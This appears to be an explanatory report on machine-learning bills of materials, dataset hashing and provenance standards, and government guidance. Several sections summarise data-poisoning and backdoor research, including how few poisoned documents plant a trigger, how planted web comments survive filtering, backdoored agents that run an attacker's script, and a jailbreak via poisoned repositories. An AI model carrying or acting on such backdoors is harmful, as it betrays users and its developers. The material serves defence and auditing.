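# Machine-learning bills of materials and dataset provenance: recording and verifying where training data comes from

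## Training data, models and the points where they can be tampered with

A machine-learning bill of materials (ML-BOM) is a machine-readable list of the datasets used to build a machine-learning model, the earlier models its developers started from, and details of how they trained it. It extends the software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists a piece of software's components and how they depend on one another. A companion practice, data version control, records the exact contents of a dataset at a given moment. Both document provenance, meaning where a dataset or model came from, who made it and what they did to it. A model's lineage is the chain of datasets, processing steps and earlier models that leads to it.

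Such records matter because nobody can determine a model's origins by inspecting the finished model. A language model's behavior is determined by its weights, which are numbers that a training program adjusts as it works through billions of words. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, compare this with ordinary software, where security tools can flag an altered line of code. An altered training example leaves no such obvious sign.

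Data poisoning means deliberately altering training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. Often the attacker wants to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, such as an odd word in a user's request. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests miss the backdoor. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training procedure and hands over a finished model. They also point out that almost all the research concerns text that an attacker inserts or replaces, and hardly any examines what an attacker could do by deleting text.

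### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns an input of any length into 64 characters. Switch one letter from lower to upper case and the result looks unrelated:

| Input | SHA-256 hash (first 16 of 64 characters) |
|---|---|
| hello | 2cf24dba5fb0a30e |
| Hello | 185f8db32271fe25 |

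If last month's hash of a file matches today's, the file hasn't changed, even if it is a terabyte in size. A mismatch shows that the file has changed, but not whether a colleague fixed a typo or an intruder planted an attack. A hash stored in the same folder as the file is of little use, because whoever alters the file can also replace the old hash with a new one.

A digital signature deals with that problem by proving that the holder of a given key approved exactly this content. The signer combines the file's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. An intruder without the private key cannot produce a valid signature for an altered file. However, a valid signature does not guarantee that the content is good or that the signer was the key's rightful owner.

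### From a web page to a released model

Take a comment that somebody leaves under an online article about car repair, and follow it into a language model.

A commenter controls the text they post on a web page, but the site's owner, or anyone who breaks into the site, can change it later, usually without outsiders knowing. The first independent record comes from the crawler, a program that visits pages and saves copies. If its operator stores the address, the time and a hash of the saved bytes, comparing hashes will reveal any later tampering with the copy and any edit to the live page between two downloads. Detecting such edits matters for datasets that consist only of lists of addresses.

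Next, software strips the page down to plain text, and filters throw most of it away. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured how often a planted comment would get through. They worked on saved pages from Common Crawl, which publishes large snapshots of the web, and swapped their own text in for real comments so as not to harm live sites. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had a comment section. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Rule-based filters then passed 28.8% of the pages that carried them, an English-language filter passed 40.4% of the remainder, and a quality filter 47.1% of what was left, which makes 5.5% for the three together. Multiplying the stages gives

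0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or about 0.13% of pages. That is small, yet it exceeds the whole of Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3 (0.067%), the open training corpus whose filters the team borrowed. The 3.4% is probably generous, since some comment sections require an account, and a commercial developer may filter harder. The route still matters: when the same team tried online advertisements instead, the text never reached the crawler's plain-text output at all.

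Whoever writes or runs those filters can change what enters the corpus, and a small edit to one threshold could let in a class of pages. To detect such a change, a developer needs the hash of the input, the exact version and settings of the filter code, and the hash of the output. Another engineer can then rerun the filter and compare the output hashes.

During filtering, a classifier (a small model that sorts text) may label the comment with a topic and a quality score. Later, human annotators write or rate example answers for the model to imitate. An annotator can change a label without changing the text, and a hash of the text alone would not reveal this. The record therefore has to cover both the text and the label, and identify the person or program that assigned the label.

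In storage, anyone with write access can alter the comment, such as an employee, a cloud administrator or an intruder with a stolen password. If the developer recorded a hash of each file when freezing the dataset, and kept the list where the storage administrators cannot edit it, the list would expose the change. It would also expose a missing file, which is useful because little is known about poisoning by deletion.

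Tampering is harder to notice during pretraining, when developers first train a model on a huge general corpus. Someone with access to that job could feed it data that isn't on the list, or change the training code. The listed dataset's hash would still match, because the dataset itself wouldn't have changed. A log that ties the dataset hashes to the code, the settings and the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) would show the change.

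Fine-tuning is further, shorter training on selected examples. Often another organisation does it, using a model and perhaps a dataset downloaded from somebody else. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that a poisoned dataset or checkpoint at this step can lead a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software, to execute an attacker's code. A signed statement that identifies the starting checkpoint and the fine-tuning data by their hashes is a useful record of this step, but it goes back no further. Unless the original developer also published a record, nobody can trace the fine-tuned model back to the car-repair comment.

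Finally, someone uploads the finished weights. Whoever controls the hosting account can replace the file, but downloaders can detect the swap by checking the file against a hash signed by the developer.

Banerjee and Aarne regard data poisoning, during pretraining or afterwards, as the main way to attack a model and give other routes lower priority. Their list of possible attackers includes nation-states, terrorist groups, company insiders and AI agents with their own aims.

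### Complete, authentic, safe

Anyone who relies on these records has to keep three questions apart.

- Is the record complete? It should list every dataset, processing step and earlier model that shaped the result.
- Is it authentic? The named party should really have issued it, and the files should be the ones it describes, unaltered since.
- Is the recorded data safe? A model trained on it should behave as its developer intends.

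Hashes and signatures help verify authenticity, but a developer can still sign an incomplete list or an accurate list of poisoned files.

Banerjee and Aarne report a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then get past the model's safety guardrails. Even if DeepSeek had listed every repository, hashed every file and signed the whole record, the data would still have been unsafe. The hashes would have matched because the text was already malicious when DeepSeek collected it. But once somebody identified the bad text, DeepSeek could have used the record to look up which datasets contained it and which models were trained on it.

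The safety of training data can depend on the mixture of files as well as on any one file. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on those lists alone, never answered in German. When 100,000 harmless number lists written for other users were added to the training data, the fine-tuned model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Using twenty times as many lists written for Michael, with no clean data, raised the rate to 4% at most.

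Their explanation is that a model trained only on poisoned examples cannot separate the trigger from the task, since the two always appear together, and that clean examples of the same task let it tell them apart. The effect requires clean data that closely resembles the poison, and the experiments only fine-tuned small models, so it may be rare in practice. Still, an auditor who tested each dataset separately would have passed both. Besides a list of datasets, an auditor needs a record of which ones the developer combined and in what amounts.

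### How many poisoned documents it takes

Researchers used to measure poisoned pretraining data as a share of the whole dataset, typically 0.1%. For a large model, that is more text than most attackers could plant. This approach implied that larger models should be safer, because they train on more clean text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of data, and ran each of the 24 combinations three times,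 producing 72 models.

The attack was meant only to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger word. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The team measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns text a low probability. Output was already visibly breaking down at a rise of 50. With 250 documents the rise passed 200 at every model size, and with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. Nobody tested a number between 100 and 250, so the true threshold may be below 250.

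Fine-tuning gave similar results. When the team trained GPT-3.5-turbo to switch into German after a trigger, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples brought the success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. In the curve they fitted, the required number of poisoned examples grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of dataset size. They suspect that success depends on how many training steps include some poisoned data.

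Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers took part, called the behaviour low-stakes and said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison models of any size, which is a broad conclusion to draw from a test that stopped at 13 billion parameters.

A backdoor may not survive later training. Souly and colleagues found that some simulated safety training cut the success rate of the German-switching backdoor to below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo and nearly to zero in Pythia, an open model. But the test favoured the defender, because the safety examples were German questions with English answers, which directly countered the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does can't target it so precisely.

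Later work supports the finding that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data, but studies differ on how many are needed. *TARE* (2026) reproduced the result on a small Pythia model with a different test set-up, and found that using more than 250 poisoned documents gave the attacker no further benefit. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant hidden tool calls in an agent. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data.

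In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, about half a million documents, to make an agent download and run an attacker's script on the user's machine. The backdoor survived clean post-training. In their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, it activated at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests when the trigger was an ordinary-looking folder path, and on 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters. General benchmark scores did not reveal the backdoor.

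With only 2,500 documents, success fell to 1.4% in a single run that used the rare string. The paper's abstract puts the 92% figure next to this smallest dose, which could mislead readers because the two belong to different triggers. Nobody has shown that a few thousand documents give near-certain control of an agent, and nobody has tested how few the folder-path trigger would need.

It is also unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that they were, but compared model sizes only at the 0.1% dose. Graf and colleagues planted a mild preference for one brand over another and found the opposite after fine-tuning. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept under 15%. Both results could be right, because a brand preference is quite different from a fixed command.

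The fixed count applies to backdoors, but the share of bad data is still the natural measure for damage to a model's general quality. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that the loss grows roughly as a power of that share.

### Why small gaps in a record matter

Small gaps in a training-data record can matter because the harm a source can do is not always proportional to its share of the corpus. When an attack needs only a fixed number of poisoned documents, a tiny share can be enough. The 13-billion-parameter model in the 2025 experiment trained on 260 billion tokens. A record that covered 99.99% of them would leave 26 million tokens unlisted, enough room for the 250 poisoned documents about 60 times over. The agent backdoor's 0.1% dose would not fit in that gap, but it would fit in the gap left by a record that covers 99.9%.

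Spot checks work poorly for the same reason. Suppose the corpus holds 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each, and 250 of them are poisoned. An auditor who reads 10,000 documents at random has about a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one, and would have to read around 720,000 to have a 50% chance.

The more poison a filter catches, the more documents an attacker has to plant. A filter that catches 99% of it raises the number needed from 250 to 25,000. At the 0.13% survival rate for web comments, an attacker who wants 250 documents in the corpus has to try commenting on roughly 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could manage. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need to catch nearly all the poison, and their own is hard to detect because it is written as ordinary technical prose.

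Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker must commit to the poisoned samples before the defender inspects the data and the model. Developers have this advantage only if they keep the exact data or a record good enough to reconstruct it. They lose it if they discard the raw crawl or never record where a supplementary dataset came from.

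## How a machine-learning bill of materials describes a model and its data

Most programs consist largely of other people's code. A programmer who needs to read a spreadsheet downloads a free package for the job, and that package usually depends on several others. In December 2021, security researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free package that Java programs use to keep logs, and companies around the world had to work out which of their products contained it. They could have searched for it if they'd had a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists a program's components, for each product.

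Two SBOM formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, already existed. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe them as the most widely adopted today in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*. The Linux Foundation's SPDX began as a way to exchange licence information. CycloneDX, from the software-security non-profit OWASP, has focused on security since its first version in March 2018. It is unclear how many people use either format. Wang and colleagues cite a survey in which 90% of 341 organisations had an SBOM strategy or planned one. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, cite another in which only about half the respondents were familiar with SBOMs.

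In 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote that SBOMs should also cover AI models and the data they depend on, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), and the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies have since backed this. CycloneDX added models and datasets in version 1.5, in June 2023. That version also introduced a section called formulation, where developers can describe how they built, trained and tested a component.

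CycloneDX released version 1.7 in October 2025, and two months later the standards body Ecma International adopted it as the second and current edition of ECMA-424, *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025). The first edition, from June 2024, covered version 1.6. CycloneDX announced version 2.0 for autumn 2026 and expected Ecma's approval in December. In that version, each conclusion in a record comes with the name of whoever reached it, their method and their evidence, so a record can include both a supplier's account and an auditor's. Existing records will remain valid, so the fields described below should carry over.

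### The text-to-speech example

CycloneDX illustrates the format with a fictional text-to-speech model from a company called Example Inc. The record is a JSON text file, which pairs each piece of information with a label. It opens with the format's name, the specification version, a serial number and the record's own version number. Then it lists two components, the model and its training dataset.

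The model's entry has the type "machine-learning-model". Programs that read the record use the type to determine which other fields to look for. The entry also gives a publisher, a name, a version (2.0) and a "bom-ref", an internal label that other entries can use to refer to this one.

The next field, pedigree, covers the model's lineage. Under "ancestors" it lists one earlier model, base-phoneme-model 0.9.0, on which Example Inc. built its own. The entry links to the earlier model's CycloneDX record and to a description of how its developer made it. A reader can follow such links back from model to model until they reach a developer who published nothing. The links in the example have no hashes, so whoever runs the website could replace the older record without anyone noticing. The format does allow hashes, since the contents list of the 2024 edition of ECMA-424 includes a hash field for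 external references.

The "modelCard" field holds most of the description. It gives the learning method (supervised, meaning the model learned from examples with known answers), the architecture, and the input and output formats. It also gives a word error rate of 3.2% on general English, with a confidence interval from 3.0% to 3.5%. Long entries cover intended users, technical limitations, ethical risks and groups the model might disadvantage. The only reference to training data in "modelCard" is the label of the second component, in a field called "datasets".

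A record can be valid without even that reference. HexDocs' *SBoM.CycloneDX.V17.ModelCard*, which documents a programming library for the format, reproduces the rule that a machine-learning model "should" have a model card and that no other type of component may have one. In technical standards "should" is a recommendation, so a file still passes validation if the developer leaves out the model card and the list of datasets inside it.

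The second component has the type "data". Its entry gives the publisher, the name "Speech Training Data", a web address, and the classification "public". The version is "SNAPSHOT", a word programmers use for a work in progress whose contents may change. The entry has no hash, so if the website's owner replaced half the recordings, the entry would still be accurate and a reader would have no way to detect the change.

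This matters even when nobody has bad intentions. Vandendriessche and colleagues mention LAION-5B, a large public image dataset in which Stanford researchers found many images of child sexual abuse. If the owner of a dataset removes such material and keeps the same address, nobody could tell from a record like the one in the example whether a model trained on the files from before or after the removal.

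### Adding a hash and a fixed version

The repair takes a few lines. Here is the start of the dataset's entry with a dated version and a hash:

```json
{
  "bom-ref": "component-t2s-training-data",
  "type": "data",
  "name": "Speech Training Data",
  "version": "2026-11-02",
  "hashes": [
    {
      "alg": "SHA-256",
      "content": "2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824"
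    }
  ]
}
```

The hash is a placeholder (the SHA-256 hash of the word "hello") and should be replaced. The web address further down should also be changed so that it leads only to the release of 2 November. If the data is private, only people with access can check the hash, but an auditor who asks for the dataset a year later can still use it to detect whether the developer has handed over a cleaned-up copy. This assumes that nobody has altered the record itself, which signatures can be used to check.

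A hash function takes one string of bytes, but a speech dataset is usually a folder of many thousands of recordings and transcripts. Somebody has to decide how to turn the folder into one string, and everyone who checks the hash has to make exactly the same choices.

The publisher can pack the folder into a single archive file and hash that file. This works if everybody downloads the publisher's archive. Two people who pack identical recordings themselves will often get archives with different hashes, because common archive formats store the date on which each file last changed and keep files in whatever order the packing program found them.

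The alternative is a manifest. A program hashes every file separately, writes one line for each with its path and its hash, sorts the lines, and then hashes the finished list. If something changes, comparing the old and new manifests shows which file it was. The publisher still has to settle some dull details:

- the sorting order, since some programs put "Zebra" before "apple";
- whether to include hidden files that an operating system adds to folders;
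- whether to hash compressed files as they are or unpack them first;
- which stage of the data to hash, such as the original download or the filtered version that went into training.

The manifest has to include file names. In speech data, a file name often links a recording to its transcript, so an attacker who swapped two names would mislabel both recordings without changing the contents of any file.

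Changing a dataset's file format also changes its hash. If an engineer converts a table of text examples into a format that loads faster, every byte may change while the examples stay the same. The old hash then no longer matches, although the model would learn the same things. A developer can hash the examples instead of the files, but must then define how to write each example as bytes.

CycloneDX has a field for the name of the hash function but none for the rest of the hashing procedure. One workable solution is to publish the manifest as a separate file, explain the procedure at the top, and link to it from the dataset's entry, along with the manifest's hash. Listing each file in the dataset as a component with its own hash is also possible, but the record would be enormous for a web-scale corpus.

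### How SPDX differs

SPDX 3.0, released in 2024, added an AI profile and a dataset profile, each a set of fields for one kind of component. As in CycloneDX, a dataset is a separate component, and its hash is optional. The two formats differ in which facts have their own fields.

| Information | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and test data | One list for both | Separate "trained on" and "tested on" links |
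| How somebody collected, cleaned and anonymised the data | Free text | A field for each |
| Noise and known bias in the data | Free text | A field for each |
| How to obtain the data | Web address | Web address and a category, such as direct download or scraping script |
| Who is responsible for the data | Owners, stewards and custodians | Supplier and originator |
| Model performance | Metric, value, subgroup and confidence interval | Metric, value and decision threshold |
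| Groups the model might harm | A structured entry for each group | Free text |
| Each dataset's share of the training mixture | No field | No field |

SPDX has the better vocabulary for anyone worried about poisoning. Its "scraping script" category is for datasets that are really programs for downloading web pages, so two people who run one in different months may get different data. The separate link for test data also helps, because poisoned test data can't plant a backdoor in the model. CycloneDX better describes how the finished model performs and for whom.

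A developer can add custom fields to a CycloneDX record, so the gap is narrower than it looks in the table. But custom fields only help people who know what they mean. A program that searches ten thousand records for datasets scraped from the web needs every record to use the same label for them.

Neither format has a field for the training mixture. SPDX can record a dataset's size, but a developer may train on a tenth of one dataset and make four passes over another. Clarke and colleagues' experiment with number lists showed that the mixture can determine whether a model acquires a backdoor.

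Both also let an author declare a list complete or incomplete. CycloneDX added this feature in version 1.3, in 2021, though the text-to-speech example doesn't use it. The declaration is useful because readers can see whether the author claims to have listed all the data or only some of it, but they still have to take the author's word for it.

### Records written by hand

Most of what the public knows about training data comes from model cards that developers write themselves and post with their models. Vandendriessche and colleagues point out that nobody can guarantee the cards are complete or accurate. A developer may forget a dataset, copy the description from an earlier model, or choose to leave something out.

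Dataset licences give an idea of how unreliable such descriptions can be, because they are fairly easy to check against the original source. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace the origins of AI training data, checked the licences of more than 1,800 text datasets in 44 collections. According to tianpan.co's *Fine-Tuning Dataset Provenance* (2026), over 70% of the licences were listed as "unspecified", and where a licence category was given, it was wrong more than half the time.

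A wrong licence doesn't make data dangerous to train on, but if dataset uploaders so often get the licence wrong, we have little reason to expect them to be more careful in recording which websites the text came from or who labelled it.

### Records scraped from model pages

The OWASP AIBOM Generator produces records automatically. A user enters the name of a model on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, and the tool collects what information it can from the model's page and files into a CycloneDX record. It also scores the record's completeness out of 100. OWASP cautions that the information varies in quality between models and that much of it is unstructured.

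In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran the tool on every public Hugging Face model with more than 100 downloads and obtained 97,940 usable records. The average score was 54.31, and no record scored above 68.7. Only 39.35% of the records named a dataset. Licence information appeared in 73.14%, technical limitations in 16.74%, and a link to a research paper in 13.5%. Records that linked to a paper were almost twice as likely to name a dataset as those that did not (64.93% against 35.35%).

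The average score is more flattering than it looks. The tool awards up to 20 points each for required fields, metadata and basic identification, 30 for the model card and 10 for external links, and then deducts a percentage if important fields are missing. Every record in the study received the full 20 points for required fields, which include such things as the format's name and the record's serial number. The tool fills those in itself. Adding up the lowest result in each category and applying the 5% deduction gives

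(20 + 8 + 14.3 + 1.8 + 5) × 0.95 ≈ 46.6,

which is exactly the lowest score in the study. A model whose publisher wrote next to nothing therefore still gets 46.6, and all the real differences between models fall within the 22 points above that.

Some of the fields with zero entries are probably empty because of the tool rather than the publishers. None of the 97,940 records contained an entry for intended use or ethical considerations, which Erfan and colleagues count as a gap in documentation. But model cards often discuss intended use, and with thousands of people writing them, a count of exactly zero more likely means that the generator never copies that information. Several other fields with zero entries, such as "autonomyType" and "standardCompliance", have names from SPDX's AI profile, although the tool writes its output in CycloneDX format.

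A filled-in field may also contain nothing useful. Nearly every record had a description of the model, but only 211 of the descriptions (0.22%) were more than placeholder text. The study recorded whether fields were present but not whether their contents were correct, so a publisher who named one small fine-tuning dataset and left out the whole pretraining corpus would count among the 39.35%.

The highest-scoring models aren't necessarily the ones with the best-documented training either. The 269 models that reached 68.7 included many compressed copies of well-known models such as Llama and Qwen, which other users had converted and re-uploaded. Their pages had plenty of links and settings to collect.

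Better software could extract more of what is on the page, and OWASP's *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025), which announced the tool's move to OWASP, lists better extraction and scoring among its aims. Even with these improvements, a tool that reads the page after training cannot detect a dataset that the developer swapped or never mentioned. Vandendriessche and colleagues object that ALOHA, a similar generator, likewise assumes that the uploaded model matches the developer's description.

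### How much generators disagree

Researchers have tested generators for ordinary software far more thoroughly, and the results are poor. Wang and colleagues ran six SBOM tools on 3,287 popular code projects written in C/C++, Java and Python. Average agreement between tools on which packages a project contained ranged from 7.84% to 12.77% across languages. The tools identified package licences correctly less than 20% of the time. When the team repeated the test a year later with newer versions, the problems persisted, and a tool's output often differed from what it had produced before.

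In *Mind the Gap*, Prado (2026) compared three SBOM generators on more than 3,000 JavaScript and Rust projects, checking their output against each project's lockfile (a list of the exact packages it installs). He found that most of the differences between the tools were systematic. They made different assumptions about which dependencies count, how to name them and how to represent them. The specifications leave these matters open, so several answers are defensible. Prado notes that SBOMs become compulsory in the EU in December 2027, and warns that a company could unknowingly fail to comply just because of the tool it chose.

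Attackers can also exploit such differences. A literature review, *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), describes a test in which generators that rely on a project's metadata often missed components. They were also vulnerable to "parser confusion", where an attacker writes a project file so that the generator misreads it and produces a false list.

None of these studies covered models or datasets, so their percentages don't directly apply to ML-BOMs, but there is reason to expect ML-BOMs to do worse. A finished model has no equivalent of the lockfile that a software project's bill of materials can be checked against, so researchers can count missing fields but can rarely tell how many datasets are missing.

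It is also less clear what the record should include. If a developer uses a small classifier to pick out good web pages, the record may or may not have to list the data that trained the classifier. If a second model wrote some of the training examples, it could count as an ancestor or only as a tool. An attacker could tamper with either the classifier or the second model to influence the final model. Two honest developers could interpret these cases differently and publish quite different lists for the same training run.

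### Records made during training

Creating the record during training is more reliable. AIBoMGen, a prototype from Ghent University, does this on a platform that the model's developer doesn't control. The developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and settings. The platform runs the training job in a sealed environment, hashes all inputs and outputs, writes a CycloneDX record and signs it. Because the platform writes the record, the developer can't leave out a dataset they uploaded.

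Producing the record takes very little time. In Vandendriessche and colleagues' tests, which ran small jobs on a single consumer machine, training took between 13 and 231 seconds, and the record added about 0.4 seconds each time. Hashing requires reading every byte, so a corpus of many terabytes would take far longer to hash, though probably still a small fraction of the time it takes to train on it.

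The platform accepts only a few approved kinds of job, in which the TensorFlow library trains a model to sort or predict from images or tables. Developers can't run their own code, because code running inside the platform could falsify the record. This restriction would rule out most serious language-model training today, which depends on custom software. The team suggests that trusted execution environments could later loosen it.

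AIBoMGen also covers only the training step. It records the hash of the dataset it receives, but not where the developer got the data or what they removed beforehand. The team states that poisoned data in a valid format will evade detection because the platform does not check data quality or intent.

*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) also describes a system that records jobs as they run. It is designed for secure research environments, where analysts can study sensitive data such as health records without taking it away. Software agents record which packages a job loads, hash the model file and the results, and look up known security flaws in the packages.

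The team reported that the system reproduced software environments with 98.7% fidelity and that 96.2% of the security flaws it flagged were correct matches. Staff time per check fell from 110 minutes to 41. But the main test took place in a simulated environment, with a model that predicts cancer outcomes using XGBoost, a program that builds decision trees from tables of data. Such a model is very different from a language model trained on web text. (The evaluation also mentions sites in Britain's National Health Service, which seems inconsistent with the description of the method.) The results mostly concern software packages, and the team did not test whether the records helped anyone prevent or detect data poisoning.

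The paper's sample record has the same weakness as CycloneDX's own. It contains hashes for the model, the software container and the output, but only a name, "Cancer Registry Dataset v5", and an identifier for the training data. If someone altered version 5 of the registry without renaming it, the entry would not change. The paper argues elsewhere that records should include dataset hashes, so this may just be an oversight. The sample also gives the model the type "ai-model", which doesn't exist in CycloneDX. The paper's checking program accepts it because it allows any text in that field, but a strict CycloneDX validator would reject the file.

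### Apache Sourcelume

The Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many widely used open-source projects, is trying to make it easier for developers to publish this information themselves. *Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026) presented the foundation's Sourcelume project in November. Sourcelume consists of a specification for provenance records, a registry that stores them and provides them on request, and tools that create a record as part of building a model.

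Sourcelume began with dataset records, which cover origin, licensing and who has held the data. The team tried them out on the Danish language corpus DFM Mímir, going through its documentation one dataset at a time. When someone later asked for the same kind of information about a model, the team had none to provide. The project has since added a training record, which refers to each dataset by a permanent identifier and gives the number of tokens the developer used and the dataset's share of the total. Neither CycloneDX nor SPDX includes these figures.

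To show how this works, the project has published a sample that uses a very small model with a full record of its training data. Starting small is sensible because one team can trace every source of a tiny corpus. The sample doesn't show that anyone could do this for hundreds of millions of web pages, where the original author of most of the text is unknown.

A developer must also mark the training record as "complete", "partial" or "undisclosed". Nierbeck and Goodyear argue that an honest refusal to disclose is worth publishing too. An honest label helps buyers avoid models of unknown origin and keeps them from mistaking a partial list for a full one. However, Sourcelume does not check whether claims are true, so a developer who left out an embarrassing dataset could still choose "complete".

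## What governments ask developers to record, and what developers disclose

Sourcelume, CycloneDX and SPDX are all voluntary, so a developer that doesn't want to disclose information about its data can ignore them. To get more of this information recorded, government cybersecurity agencies publish lists of what a bill of materials should contain, but these are also voluntary. The European Union and California have passed binding laws, but these mostly require a written summary and were designed more for copyright holders and consumers than for security.

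### The G7's elements for datasets

The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies first outlined an "SBOM for AI", their name for an ML-BOM, in June 2025, in BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). BSI is Germany's cybersecurity agency, which led the work with its Italian counterpart. The detailed list came out on 12 May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. In it, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group sets out 50 elements in seven clusters:

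- Metadata (10 elements) describes the record itself: who wrote it, when, with which tool and at what stage of development. It also includes the writer's digital signature.
- System-level properties (9) cover the whole product, including how data moves between its parts and what happens to users' data.
- Models (13) covers each model's name, version, hash, lineage, training methods and licence.
- Datasets properties (10) covers the data used at any point in the model's life.
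- Infrastructure (2) covers the software and hardware that the system runs on.
- Security properties (4) covers protective measures, certifications and where to look up known flaws.
- Key performance indicators (2) covers security test results and operating figures such as uptime.

The ten dataset elements are the part that matters most here.

| Dataset element | What the developer records |
|---|---|
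| Name | A public name for the dataset |
| Description | Its use, such as pretraining, fine-tuning or evaluation, and possibly whether it is private |
| Content | Subject matter, file structure and type of data, such as images or audio |
| Identifier | A web address or another reference that fits only this dataset |
| Hash | A cryptographic hash of the dataset file |
| Provenance | Sources, creator, collection method, cleaning and labelling steps, and the method behind any synthetic data |
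| Statistical properties | Figures such as the mean and variance, where relevant |
| Sensitivity | Whether it holds personal, copyrighted, financial, medical or national-security data |
| Dependency relationship | Software for creating, labelling, filtering and maintaining the data, and any dataset it largely derives from |
| Licence | A link to the licence |

CycloneDX and SPDX can record nearly all of this. The list improves on CycloneDX's own text-to-speech example, which gave no hash for its training data. It also partly settles whether a record should mention the small classifier that picks out good web pages, because it lists filtering tools under the dependency relationship. However, the guidance does not cover the data used to train the classifier.

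The working group should ask for more detail about dataset hashes. For models, it asks for the hash and the name of the hash function, but for datasets it asks only for the hash. It also assumes that a dataset is one file, and has no element for explaining how a developer hashed a folder. It asks for a version and a timestamp for models but not for datasets. No element covers how much of each dataset went into the training mixture, which is also missing from CycloneDX and SPDX.

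The working group describes the elements as "not mandatory", and they create no standard or legal requirement. In a short notice, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French agency ANSSI says it expects the document to change as AI develops. The working group warns that such a record is "not sufficient" on its own to make the supply chain more secure, and it wants organisations to connect the records to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. Those tools look up known flaws, so they would help with a poisoned dataset only after somebody had found the poison and published a warning naming the dataset.

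### The general SBOM guidance of July 2026

Eleven weeks later, CISA published new guidance for software in general, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The US agency and 17 other bodies, from 14 countries in all, wrote it to replace a list from 2021. The new list has 17 data fields, ten of them new, including a hash for each component and a signature from the record's author.

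The guidance applies to AI software but adds no fields for it. CISA notes that the contents of model cards and data cards might be useful, and refers readers to the G7 document. A company could follow the July list fully and still leave out its training data, because the component hash is for "executable" files (programs) and an SBOM may exclude files that are not code. The list covers less than CISA wanted in 2023, when it wrote that SBOMs should include a model's data.

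The omission is easy to overlook because CISA also says that readers should be able to assume they are safe from a flaw in a component if the SBOM doesn't list it. They can't assume this about a poisoned dataset, because SBOMs aren't required to list datasets.

Authors must say whether a missing entry is unknown or withheld, a distinction that is also useful for training data. The document does not cover how to confirm that a record is accurate and complete. CISA suggests that buyers analyse the finished program to find unlisted components, but that would not reveal a model's datasets.

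The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of digital products to prepare an SBOM covering software components, but the binding rules on training data are in other laws.

### The EU's public summary

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. They must use a form from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

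*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the form as a six-page Word document with three parts. The first identifies the developer, the model and the broad types of data. The second lists the sources: public datasets, private datasets, scraped web pages, user data, synthetic data and any others. The third covers the removal of illegal content and limits on text and data mining, which copyright holders can opt out of. According to the Act's preamble, the summary should be broad in scope rather than technically detailed.

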